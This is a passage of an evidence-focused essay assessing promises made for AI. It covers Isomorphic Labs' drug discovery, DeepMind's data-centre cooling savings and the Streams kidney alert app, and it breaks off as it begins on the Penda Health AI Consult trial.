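Suppose discovery takes four years, and animal tests, trials and approval take another eight. If AI halves the time for discovery, the total falls from twelve years to ten:

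4 / 2 + 8 = 10

Patients get the drug two years sooner. If discovery took no time at all, they would still wait eight years.

Now suppose a company puts ten drugs a year into trials and 90 percent of them fail. Its approvals are the number of drugs entering trials multiplied by the share that succeed:

10 × 0.1 = 1 a year

Faster discovery alone changes neither number. The company gets a one-off gain of two approvals because every drug arrives two years earlier, but the rate then returns to one a year. The company could use the time it saves to put twenty drugs a year into trials and win two approvals, but it would have to pay for twice as many trials, which account for nearly all of the cost. If AI instead cut the failure rate from 90 to 80 percent, the original ten drugs would yield two approvals a year with no extra trials.

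The failure rate therefore matters more than speed for the number of new medicines. Isomorphic's managers promise to lower it. Murdoch told Nolan that he wanted researchers to be 100 percent convinced that a drug will work before they test it in people. Hassabis told Garfinkle that the company was building a process to do "maybe dozens of drugs each year". If he meant approved drugs, two dozen a year at today's success rate would require 240 drugs to enter trials each year.

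Fiona Marshall, president of biomedical research at Novartis, an Isomorphic partner, thinks a larger speedup is possible than the one in the worked example. She told Garfinkle that AI could halve the whole process, to about five years on average, with most of the time saved in discovery. She did not expect it to shrink much further, because companies would still have to deal with human biology and test for safety.

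### AI-discovered drugs in trials

Since Isomorphic has no results in people, the best evidence on whether AI can lower the failure rate comes from other companies, and there is little of it. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that few AI drugs have reached trials. These drugs tend to do better than traditional ones in Phase I, but the advantage may not last into later phases. This may be because Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI has become better at designing such molecules than at choosing targets. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug failed to get beyond an early trial.

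Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the furthest along in development of the drugs that Bilodeau and others follow closely. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. About 5 million people have the disease, and they live for three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a page from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors worked on the trial. Insilico used one AI system to pick the target, a protein called TNIK that is involved in scarring, and another to generate a molecule that blocks it.

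*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the Phase IIa trial, a small, early Phase II trial. Doctors in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, and the drug passed. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes side effects including occasional liver problems and diarrhoea.

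The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which normally falls as the disease progresses. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, reports that capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 mg once a day, the highest once-daily dose, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Blood markers linked to scarring also fell, but the review *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* still treats the drug's efficacy as unconfirmed.

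An improvement is striking in a disease where doctors usually hope only to slow the decline. But each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual cases could have greatly changed the average, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. Insilico is now running a Phase III trial with 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, which will compare the yearly loss of lung capacity on the drug and on a placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September 2026. Each patient takes part for 52 weeks, so full results can't arrive before September 2027, and recruitment will probably delay them further.

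In October 2026 Bristol Myers Squibb announced mixed Phase III results for admilparant, another drug for the same disease, from a larger trial of about 1,255 patients. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the 60 mg dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity, but the result for the 120 mg dose was not statistically significant. Admilparant could become another alternative to rentosertib, alongside nerandomilast, which US regulators approved in October 2025. Rentosertib's extra benefit will depend on how much it adds to the treatments patients can already take, which a trial against a placebo won't fully measure.

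Insilico's record is better evidence on speed. *AI Meets IPF* (2025), by the company's researchers, reported an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a drug for trials, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. The 13-month figure is the company's own, but it makes the halving in the worked example look realistic. The paper also said that no drug discovered with AI had yet made it through clinical testing.

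### How long to wait

There is a good case for giving Isomorphic more time. By Garfinkle's figures, an ordinary project takes at least five years to reach trials, and the company is about five years old. It spent part of that time building its models, and it says it wants to work on cancers that have resisted earlier drugs. A first trial in 2027 would still be quick by industry standards. Holding back a mediocre drug to design a better one may also be wise, because a failed trial costs far more than another year of chemistry.

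Drug companies that have seen some of Isomorphic Labs' work continue to sign agreements with it. In 2024, Eli Lilly paid $45 million upfront and Novartis paid $37.5 million, and Novartis expanded its agreement a year later. In November 2026, the company also announced a collaboration with MSD (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). These deals are a favourable but weak sign, because the upfront payments are small compared with the cost of a trial and most of the remaining money depends on results.

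However, the industry's usual pace is a weaker excuse for Isomorphic than for other companies, because Isomorphic promised to beat it. If its technology could already cut discovery to "weeks or months", five years should have been enough to produce a drug for trials.

The end of 2027 is a reasonable deadline for the claim about speed. Missing the 2026 date by a few weeks would make little difference to patients. But if nobody has received an Isomorphic drug by then, two years after the original date, the company will have taken at least six years to reach trials. A fast conventional project can reach trials in six years without Isomorphic's technology.

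The claim about failure rates needs more drugs and more time. Suppose Isomorphic's methods raised the chance of success in trials to 50 percent, which is far below the certainty Murdoch hopes for. The chance that its first five drugs all fail would then be:

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 percent

At the usual success rate of 10 percent, the chance that all five drugs fail would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. One failure would be weak evidence, but five in a row would be strong evidence against a large improvement. If the first drugs enter trials in 2027, several should have Phase II results by the end of 2032. Five failures and no successes by then would be strong evidence against the promise. Rentosertib's Phase III trial is an earlier test of AI drug discovery in general, although a good result would be evidence for Insilico's methods and not for AlphaFold.

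### "Solve all disease"

Isomorphic says its mission is to "solve all disease". Hassabis told Garfinkle that this might be possible "over the next 10 to 20 years". He avoids the word "cure" and explained that by solving disease he means having a repeatable process for designing treatments as people need them. He did not say how many diseases the process must treat, or how well. In a later interview, *Demis Hassabis on his rush to 'solve all disease'* (Garfinkle, 2026), he declined to give a timeline for trials and said, "We don't measure ourselves by one individual program."

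That is a sensible way to run a company that expects most of its drugs to fail, but it leaves outsiders with no way to measure progress toward an aspiration like "solve all disease". Investors and governments may still take the aspiration seriously. When the UK's public AI fund invested in May 2026, Isomorphic had not yet tested a drug in people, but Sovereign AI (2026) wrote that the company was "compressing decades of pharmaceutical research into years".

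## Cooling data centres with machine learning

In July 2016 DeepMind announced that machine learning had cut the energy Google uses to cool its data centres by "up to 40 percent", which it reported as a measured result, not a forecast. Data centres are buildings full of computers that run services such as Google Search and YouTube, and removing their heat takes a lot of electricity. Engineers can test this kind of saving much faster than doctors can test a drug, by turning the machine learning system on and off and reading the electricity meter.

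### The 2016 test

Evans and Gao (2016) reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that a test cut the energy used for cooling at one site by 40 percent, which reduced the site's "overall PUE overhead" by 15 percent. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.12, the overhead is the extra 0.12 units of energy the building uses for every unit that goes to the computers. Cooling is only part of this overhead, so the second percentage is smaller. The test also produced the lowest PUE the site had ever recorded.

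The published evidence was a graph of one "typical day of testing" at a working data centre. PUE dropped sharply when the team turned the system's recommendations on, stayed low, and jumped back up when the team turned them off.

This is good evidence that the system lowered PUE at that site on that day, since the weather and the computing load are unlikely to have changed at exactly the same moments. It is much weaker evidence about a whole year or other sites. Evans and Gao did not name the data centre or give the number of test days. They described the saving both as "up to" 40 percent for Google's data centres, which is a best result, and as a 40 percent cut that the system could "consistently achieve", which is an ordinary one.

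### From recommendations to direct control

In a data centre, the best setting for each pump, chiller (a large refrigeration machine) or cooling tower depends on the other machines, the weather and the computers' workload. Each site also has its own layout, so engineers can't write a rule for every situation. The 2016 system learned these relationships from past data, in four steps.

1. The team collected records from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, power use, pump speeds and the settings that operators had chosen.
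2. They trained a group of neural networks to predict the site's average future PUE from those records. The system could then look for settings with a low predicted PUE.
3. They trained two more groups of networks to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would keep the data centre within its operating limits.
4. Human operators reviewed the recommendations and changed the settings themselves.

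The operators told DeepMind that the last step took too much effort and supervision. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes a version, announced in 2018, that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system takes new sensor readings and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use. It discards any whose effects it can't predict with confidence or that break the operators' safety rules, and sends the most efficient of the rest to the data centre. A local control system checks these settings against its own limits before applying them. Operators can switch the AI off at any time, and the ordinary rule-based controls then take over.

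This version saved around 30 percent on average after only a few months in "multiple" Google data centres. DeepMind had restricted it to a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability, and expected the savings to grow. An average over several sites is more informative than a best result from one, but DeepMind did not say how many sites it included or exactly what baseline it used. It also wrote only of "energy savings", which in context must mean energy for cooling.

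### What a 40 percent cut is worth

The two figures from 2016 show how much of the overhead was due to cooling. If cooling's share of the overhead is *c*, then:

0.40 × *c* = 0.15, so *c* = 0.375

Cooling therefore made up 37.5 percent of the overhead at the test site. The rest was energy the AI did not affect, such as electrical losses. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, the page where the company publishes its PUE figures, says that those figures also include substations, water treatment, offices, and staff cafeterias and gyms.

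Suppose the site had a PUE of 1.12, the average for Google's large data centres at the time. A 15 percent cut in overhead lowers the PUE by:

0.15 × 0.12 = 0.018

The PUE falls from 1.12 to about 1.10. As a share of all the energy the site uses, the saving is:

0.018 / 1.12 ≈ 1.6 percent

The same calculation works for the 2018 figure and for less efficient data centres. Google gives the industry's average PUE as 1.56. The table uses 37.5 percent as cooling's share of the overhead in every case, although the true share probably varies.

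| Reduction in | 2016 result | 2018 result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling energy | 40 percent | 30 percent |
| Overhead | 15 percent | 11 percent |
| Total energy at a PUE of 1.12 | 1.6 percent | 1.2 percent |
| Total energy at a PUE of 1.56 | 5.4 percent | 4.0 percent |

A saving of 1.6 percent is worth having for a company with Google's electricity bill. In 2017, however, the energy news site Current± reported that DeepMind had cut electricity usage at Google's data centres by 15 percent, about nine times the figure in the table. A cut that large would have been impossible at a PUE of 1.12, because all overhead combined made up less than 11 percent of total energy.

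The table also shows that the method could save proportionally more in other companies' data centres than in Google's, which were already very efficient. Much of the promised benefit therefore depended on whether those companies adopted it.

### Google's efficiency since 2016

Every quarter, Google publishes the average PUE of its large data centres over the previous twelve months. It stayed at 1.12 from late 2012 until the third quarter of 2017, more than a year after the announcement. It then fell to 1.11 at the end of 2017 and 1.10 at the end of 2019, and was 1.09 in 2025.

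If Google had achieved the full 2016 saving at every site and changed nothing else, its average power usage effectiveness (PUE) would have fallen to about 1.10. It reached 1.10 three and a half years after the announcement, which is consistent with a gradual and successful roll-out. But Google was making other changes too, several of which can affect PUE as much as the AI was supposed to.

Ordinary engineering can also lower PUE. In early 2012, before DeepMind was part of Google, new cooling equipment at two data centres cut their quarterly PUEs from 1.22 and 1.19 to 1.14. Each of those improvements was more than twice as large as the 0.018 calculated above. A new data centre also becomes more efficient as it fills up with computers. The average changes when Google opens new campuses, such as those in Ohio with PUEs of 1.04 to 1.06, or closes old ones. The quarterly figure is also usually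 0.02 or 0.03 higher in summer than in winter.

New campuses can't explain the whole fall. Google first published figures for individual campuses in mid-2016, when it listed thirteen. By 2025, PUE had fallen at eleven of them and risen slightly at the other two, in Iowa and Oklahoma. Singapore improved the most, from 1.21 to 1.12. The figures don't show whether AI, new equipment or fuller buildings made the older sites more efficient.

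Google could largely settle the question by publishing when each campus began using AI control. An evaluator could then apply difference-in-differences to nearly ten years of quarterly figures, comparing campuses that had just switched with those that had not. The comparison would need to account for the possibility that Google started with the sites where it expected the largest savings. Without the dates, nobody outside the company can separate the effect of AI control from that of other changes.

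### Growth in electricity use

Google's electricity use has grown far faster than any efficiency gain could offset. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* gives a total of 43.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) for 2025, of which data centres used 42.4 TWh. The report is a limited review of the environmental figures of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and is less thorough than a full examination. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported that total electricity demand grew 37 percent in one year, after growing 27 percent the year before. Demand was about 3.5 times its 2019 level.

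Google's data centres alone used 38.4 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026) reported the increase as 11.8 TWh.

A generous estimate of the AI's contribution assumes that the system runs in every data centre and cuts overhead by the full 15 percent. At a PUE of 1.09, the computers used about 38.9 TWh of the 42.4 TWh, and the overhead was 3.5 TWh. Without the AI, the overhead would have been:

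3.5 / 0.85 ≈ 4.1 TWh

The saving is then about 0.6 TWh a year, or 5 percent of the increase in electricity use in 2025. The whole improvement in PUE from 1.12 to 1.09, from all causes, saves only about 1.2 TWh a year at the 2025 level of computing.

The cooling system did not cause this growth, and Google would presumably have used slightly more electricity without it. But Evans and Gao presented the result as a way to help address climate change, "one of the biggest challenges of all". If the system works as described, it saves Google electricity, though very little compared with what the company's new AI data centres need.

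### Tests in two commercial buildings

The best published test of the method took place outside Google's data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, which makes building control systems. The experiments took place at a plant that cools several university buildings and at a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

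The algorithm was similar to the one in Google's data centres. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its decisions by learning from the results of earlier ones. Every five minutes it evaluated around 100,000 combinations of settings and discarded those it predicted would break a limit, such as one on water temperature. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but sometimes tried one whose result was less certain to gather new data. The team retrained the networks each day on all the data recorded so far.

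One of its successful strategies was to run the cooling towers harder than the normal controls did. The towers used more electricity, but the colder water they supplied cut the chillers' electricity use by more than that increase. A rule that optimised each machine's efficiency separately would not produce this strategy.

Luo and colleagues compared the AI with Trane's rule-based controller in an A/B test. They alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site, so that both ran under roughly the same mix of weather and building use. They left out data from the first two hours after each switch to keep one controller's settings from affecting the other's results.

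They also grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and by how much cooling the building needed. They compared the two controllers only within each group, so a mild hour under the AI was never compared with a hot hour under the rules. The final result was an average over the groups, weighted by the time spent in each.

With the AI in control, the plant that produces chilled water used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, while conditions stayed about as comfortable. The percentage saving for a whole building would be smaller.

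The design is much stronger than a graph of one day, but the results may still overstate or understate the savings for a typical building over a full year. Engineers had tuned Trane's controller before the test, which made it harder to beat, and Luo and colleagues expect larger savings against an average plant. But both tests took place mostly outside the hottest and coldest parts of the year, and the AI saved less in hot weather and when demand was high, because machines running close to full capacity leave less room for improvement. A midsummer test might therefore have found a smaller percentage saving, in the season when cooling uses the most energy. All the researchers worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, so the tests were not independent.

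Savings of 9 and 13 percent are well below the 30 and 40 percent reported for data centres. Differences between the buildings may account for some of the gap. Cooling demand is fairly steady in a Google data centre but changes with the number of people in a shopping centre, and the commercial plants had several chillers to coordinate. The stricter measurement may also account for some of the gap, but nobody can tell how much without a similar test in a data centre, which Google could run by alternating days there too.

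### The promised publication and roll-out

In 2016, Evans and Gao said they planned to use the system more widely and to explain in "an upcoming publication" how they had built it, so that other operators could benefit.

Google rolled out the system at least in part, with the 2018 version running in several of its data centres. BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020) still listed it among the products DeepMind developed for its parent company. The number of data centres using it today is not public.

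DeepMind kept its promise to publish, but late and incompletely. Its 2018 post describes the control cycle and the safety checks in general terms, with too little detail for another company to copy them. The paper by Luo and colleagues contains the algorithm, the inputs and a frank list of practical difficulties, but it came six years after the promise and covers the version for commercial buildings. It would help an engineer build such a system, but not check the original 40 percent figure.

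The technology also spread through people who left DeepMind. Jim Gao, who co-wrote the 2016 announcement, founded Phaidra in 2019 with a former DeepMind engineer and a specialist in industrial controls. Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise* describes the Google result as "up to 40% energy reduction" in a single facility. This supports the view that 40 percent was the best result at one site. But the description omits the word "cooling", so it suggests a cut in all energy use, about 25 times larger than 1.6 percent.

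Google does not seem to have turned industrial cooling into a major product for other companies. Its *2026 Environmental Report* credits nine products with "enabled" emissions reductions for customers and partners. These include home thermostats and route planning, but no industrial cooling system.

### The hope of saving 10 percent of Britain's energy

DeepMind's founders soon suggested that its algorithms could save energy nationwide. At a conference in November 2016, Suleyman said the algorithms were general and should deliver "similar sorts of performance" elsewhere if the company had access to the controls, Current± reported. In March 2017 Hassabis told the Financial Times that DeepMind was in early talks with National Grid, the operator of Britain's electricity transmission network. Environment + Energy Leader's *DeepMind and National Grid in Talks to Use AI* (2017) quoted him as saying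 it would be "amazing" to save 10 percent of the country's energy use "without any new infrastructure, just from optimization".

He expressed this as a hope and set no date, but the figure still needed some support, and the data-centre result offers little. Cutting cooling energy by 40 percent saved about 1.6 percent of a site's total energy. A 10 percent saving for a country would be about six times as large in proportion, and DeepMind would have had far less control over a national energy system.

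Hassabis saw "no reason" not to think of a national grid in the same way as a data centre, but a grid operator has much less control. Google owns its data centres, has sensors throughout them and can change almost every setting, while a grid operator has to match the supply of electricity to demand from millions of homes and businesses whose equipment it doesn't control. Better forecasts of supply and demand could reduce the need for backup power stations and make it easier to use wind and solar power, which was one of DeepMind's stated interests. These benefits would mostly change where electricity comes from and what it costs, rather than how much people use.

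National Grid was more cautious, telling City A.M. (*Google's DeepMind is in talks with National Grid*) that it was "in the very early stages" of exploring what DeepMind could offer and that there was no guarantee of an agreement. The talks had reportedly lapsed by 2019, though the date and the reasons are hard to confirm. There is no public sign of a joint system or any measured saving.

National Grid did take part in an AI trial in December 2025, with a different company, Emerald AI, in which National Grid's investment arm holds a stake. According to National Grid, Emerald AI adjusted the electricity use of a London data centre as conditions changed. The trial's purpose was to reduce the data centre's demand at peak times, so that the grid could connect more data centres sooner.

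## Hospital alert apps

Hospital software is hard to test because patients differ and better care does not always lead to better health. Two tools have had unusually thorough evaluations: Streams, the kidney app that DeepMind built with the Royal Free London trust, and AI Consult, which uses an OpenAI model in Kenyan clinics. Both improved parts of the care that staff gave, but neither has yet clearly improved patients' health.

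### How Streams worked

As many as one in five emergency patients have acute kidney injury (AKI). Infections, dehydration, harmful drugs and blockages can cause it. Doctors usually detect it by measuring creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood, but the level can take hours or days to rise after the damage.

Connell, Montgomery and colleagues (2017), in *Service evaluation of the implementation of a digitally-enabled care pathway*, described how the Royal Free Hospital handled these tests before the app. Ward doctors usually read blood results in a batch at the end of the day. If they wanted a kidney specialist, they had to page one, who then looked up the patient's records by hand. Streams replaced this with a faster route:

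1. The app received each creatinine result from the laboratory and applied the NHS algorithm, a fixed set of rules that compares the result with the patient's earlier ones and grades any injury from 1 to 3.
2. It sent an alert to the iPhone of the kidney specialist on duty, with the patient's history and recent results. Critical care nurses received the alerts for grades 2 and 3.
3. The specialist decided in the app how urgent the case was.
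4. If the patient needed a visit, the team followed a written care protocol and left instructions for the ward staff in the notes.
5. The app sent another alert if the injury got worse or had not cleared up after 48 hours.

None of these steps used machine learning. In DeepMind's announcement of the results, *Using AI to give doctors a 48-hour head start on life-threatening illness*, Suleyman and King (2019) acknowledged that Streams "doesn't use artificial intelligence at the moment". The results are therefore evidence about a well-designed phone app and a reorganised team, not about AI.

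### The promises of 2016

Royal Free London promised an "immediate improvement" for AKI patients. It also promised that staff would get alerts in seconds instead of hours, which would help reduce the 10,000 preventable deaths a year in UK hospitals. It expected Streams to free over half a million hours a year for direct patient care at the trust, "the equivalent of having over 150 more nurses".

The trust did not explain how it calculated the hours. The closest source it listed was a 2008 study of how hospital doctors spend their time. The two figures also do not match well. A full-time nurse works fewer than 2,000 hours a year, so half a million hours would equal at least 250 nurses.

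The promise about hours applied to a later version of Streams, which would also cover conditions such as sepsis and let staff assign tasks to each other. The trust gave no separate deadline, but its agreement with DeepMind ran for five years, until November 2021.

### The evaluations

The evaluation team compared AKI patients at the Royal Free between May and September 2017, when Streams was in full use, with patients from May 2016 to January 2017. They made the same comparison at Barnet Hospital, which belongs to the same trust but did not have the app. Connell and colleagues studied patients who already had AKI when they arrived at the emergency department. *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (2019) covers those who developed it later in their stay.

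The main outcome, which the team chose in advance, was whether a patient's creatinine had fallen to no more than 20 percent above its usual level by the time they left hospital. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no change, and the brackets give the 95 percent confidence interval.

| Measure | Patients | Change at the Royal Free | Comparison with Barnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney recovery | Emergency | Odds ratio 1.03 (0.56 to 1.87) | No significant difference |
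| Kidney recovery | Inpatient | Odds ratio 1.00 (0.58 to 1.71) | No significant difference |
| Unrecognised AKI | Emergency | From 12.4 to 3.3 percent | None made |
| Median time until doctors dealt with harmful drugs | Emergency | From 207.5 to 145 minutes | None made |
| Cardiac arrests | Whole hospital | Down 45 percent | No significant difference |
| Average cost per admission | Inpatient | Down £2,323 | Down £2,123 more than at Barnet |

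The promised immediate improvement in kidney recovery did not appear in either group. Deaths, transfers to intensive care and readmissions showed no convincing change either, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit or harm. The 2017 plan was based on about 100 patients a week. The Royal Free had only about 51 confirmed cases a week, and each of the two papers covered only some of them.

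Cardiac arrests fell by 45 percent at the Royal Free, but they also fell at Barnet, the comparison hospital, so Streams may not have caused the drop. However, Barnet was running its own projects on sepsis and deteriorating patients, which may have hidden a real benefit of the app. The Royal Free also had less room to improve than most hospitals. Before Streams, about 15 percent of its AKI patients died within 30 days, compared with 18 percent nationally.

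The fall in unrecognised cases, from 33 of 266 to 8 of 242, is the best result for Streams, but there is no comparison figure from Barnet. The researchers counted a case as recognised only if someone had written it in the patient's notes, and the new procedure required the specialist team to add a protocol sheet and a sticker to those notes, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. Doctors dealt with harmful drugs about an hour sooner, which suggests that care changed too, although this figure comes from only 71 patients.

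### Costs and staff time

The cost figure is a difference-in-differences estimate. After adjustment for differences between patients, the average cost of an admission fell from £12,177 to £9,853 at the Royal Free and from £7,508 to £7,307 at Barnet:

(12,177 − 9,853) − (7,508 − 7,307) = £2,123

The 95 percent interval runs from £222 to £4,024, so the saving could be small or large. The estimate compares the same five months of 2016 and 2017. When the researchers included all nine months before the app, the estimated saving was £1,631. Neither figure includes the cost of the technology. The researchers concluded that Streams would save money if it cost less than about £1,600 per patient.

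The source of the saving is unclear. No single component of the cost changed significantly, and inpatients stayed longer at both hospitals after the app was introduced. A few very expensive patients also have a large effect on the average. The unadjusted median cost fell by £687 at the Royal Free and rose by £62 at Barnet, a difference of about £750, so the saving on a typical patient was probably well below £2,123.

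Neither paper measured the hours that staff saved. Connell, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 2)*, asked staff about their experience, and users said the app gave them better access to patient information and sped up specialist care. Suleyman and King also reported that clinicians said they saved "up to two hours a day". Even if all 47 users had saved two hours every day of the year, the total would have been:

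47 × 2 × 365 ≈ 34,000 hours

That is about 7 percent of the promised half a million, and it is a very generous estimate, since the 47 users shared six phones and only a few were on duty at once. A version for the whole trust could have saved much more, but no one appears to have published a measurement of its savings.

### How DeepMind announced the results

On 31 July 2019 Suleyman and King wrote that, according to the evaluation, Streams had saved staff time, improved care and helped the hospital miss fewer cases of AKI. They did not mention that kidney recovery, the main outcome, had not changed. They also wrote that doctors would need to act earlier "to improve patient outcomes even further", which implies that outcomes had already improved.

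They also wrote that specialists reviewed urgent cases within 15 minutes, when this "might otherwise have taken several hours". In the evaluations, the median times were 11.5 minutes for emergency patients and 14 minutes for inpatients. Half of the alerts took longer, and a quarter took about an hour or more. These times measure how soon a specialist looked at the alert on a phone, not how soon anyone saw the patient. The researchers had no equivalent figure from before the app, so they could not say how much time it saved.

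The announcement gives the cost saving as 17 percent, which matches £2,123 out of £12,177, but doesn't mention the wide interval around the estimate or that it excludes the cost of the technology. It also credits the evaluation to researchers at University College London, but Suleyman and King co-wrote the paper on emergency patients. Several of the researchers were paid advisers to DeepMind, and the one who collected the data had joined the company full-time in 2018. According to *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)*, DeepMind took no part in collecting or analysing the data. The problem lies in the publicity, since the papers openly report the disappointing main result.

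### The 48-hour prediction model

The announcement's headline was about a different system, which did use AI. DeepMind had trained a neural network on the health records of US military veterans to predict AKI up to 48 hours before doctors would normally diagnose it. Earlier warning could address a weakness of Streams, because creatinine rises only after the damage has begun.

Suleyman and King wrote that the model correctly predicted 9 out of 10 cases that went on to need dialysis. *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?*, a review of such models, reports that among 703,782 patients, the model predicted 90.2 percent of the cases that needed dialysis but only 55.8 percent of all acute kidney injury (AKI) cases. It did best on the most serious cases, which matter most. But DeepMind tested it only on past records, so no doctor acted on its warnings, and the test could not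 show whether earlier treatment would have helped.

US veterans are mostly men, which raised doubts about how well the model would work for other patients. Researchers who later rebuilt it reportedly found it less accurate for women, both among veterans and at an ordinary teaching hospital. Retraining it on more balanced data largely fixed the problem at the teaching hospital but not among the veterans. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* cites a multinational study which found that most such models have not been evaluated under realistic conditions.

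DeepMind said its team would look for safe ways to add predictive models to Streams. There is no public sign that the 48-hour model ever guided patients' treatment.

### Patient records and the end of Streams

In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free trust had not fully complied with the law when it gave DeepMind patient records, reportedly covering about 1.6 million people. According to the 2017 evaluation plan, the ruling mainly concerned a period when the trust was testing the app's safety on real records before doctors used it. The trust had treated this testing as part of direct patient care, which would not have required separate consent. The Commissioner disagreed, and also found that the trust had not told patients enough about the project. The trust accepted the ruling and agreed to make changes.

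A kidney alert needs earlier blood results for comparison, and a hospital can't know in advance which patients will come back. That is a reasonable argument for giving a working app access to many records, but a weaker one during a test, when no patient could yet benefit. DeepMind had appointed nine unpaid Independent Reviewers to scrutinise its health work, but a public regulator made the ruling.

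The Streams team moved to Google Health, and in September 2019 the trust replaced its DeepMind agreements with new ones. Google reportedly withdrew the app in 2021, the year the original partnership was due to end. The hospital therefore lost a tool its staff liked before anyone had run the larger, multi-hospital evaluation that the researchers had recommended.

### Other trials of kidney alerts

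Randomised trials of similar alerts can show whether the Royal Free's result was unusual. The review *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes the first, which Perry Wilson and colleagues ran at the University of Pennsylvania. They assigned 1,201 patients to an alert and 1,192 to usual care. After seven days, the two groups did not differ on a combined measure of creatinine, dialysis and death. The alerts also did not lead doctors to call in more kidney specialists or prescribe fewer harmful drugs.

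Wilson's team then ran a larger trial in six US hospitals, published in the BMJ in 2021. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports that the results varied widely between hospitals. The alerts reportedly brought no overall benefit, and more patients died in the alert group at the non-teaching hospitals, which is a reason not to assume that alerts are harmless.

The trial most similar to Streams took place in China. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a set of recommended treatments in 2,208 patients. The alert led doctors to diagnose AKI more often and treat it more actively, but kidney function did not improve. These results closely match those from London.

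The combined evidence is slightly more favourable. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Patients whose doctors received alerts were no less likely to die, but their kidney injury was less likely to get worse. They were also more likely to have dialysis, which could mean that doctors treated them sooner or treated some of them unnecessarily. Alerts may therefore help some patients, but there is little evidence that they save many lives.

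### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship, and treat almost every kind of illness. OpenAI presented the partnership as a way to close the "model-implementation gap", the difference between what models can do and how people use them in practice.

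The tool runs inside the electronic medical record, where a model checks each section, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescription, when the clinician finishes it. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell if it has advice the clinician can choose to read, and a red warning if it finds a possible safety problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning before going on, but still makes every decision.

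*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda gave an AI decision-support tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the model ran in the background without showing them its output. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

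Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57 to 49 percent. Korom and colleagues calculated that the tool would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 visits a year if all of Penda's clinicians used it.

The study is good evidence that the tool changed what clinicians wrote, and probably how they treated patients. But the panel saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the apparent improvement may come from fuller notes rather than better care. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the panel and took part in the analysis.

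Some of the effect came from management. During the first month, clinicians often ignored the red warnings, and treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which was not statistically significant. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians who had the tool, and showed each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The 13 percent figure comes from this later period, so it measures the tool and the coaching together.

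Penda had also made large improvements without AI. In 2019 and 2020 it introduced simpler reminders based on fixed rules, along with other efforts to improve care. Within a year, the rate at which clinicians followed national guidelines rose from 40 to over 90 percent. The rules covered only some common conditions, so Penda wanted a more flexible tool, but most of the progress on those conditions did not come from AI.

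The study found no significant effect on how patients felt. In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. Only about 39 percent of patients answered the call, and the study was too small to reliably detect a difference this small. Patients' reports can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek more treatment elsewhere, perhaps because they had been given the drugs they wanted.

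### The randomised trial of AI Consult

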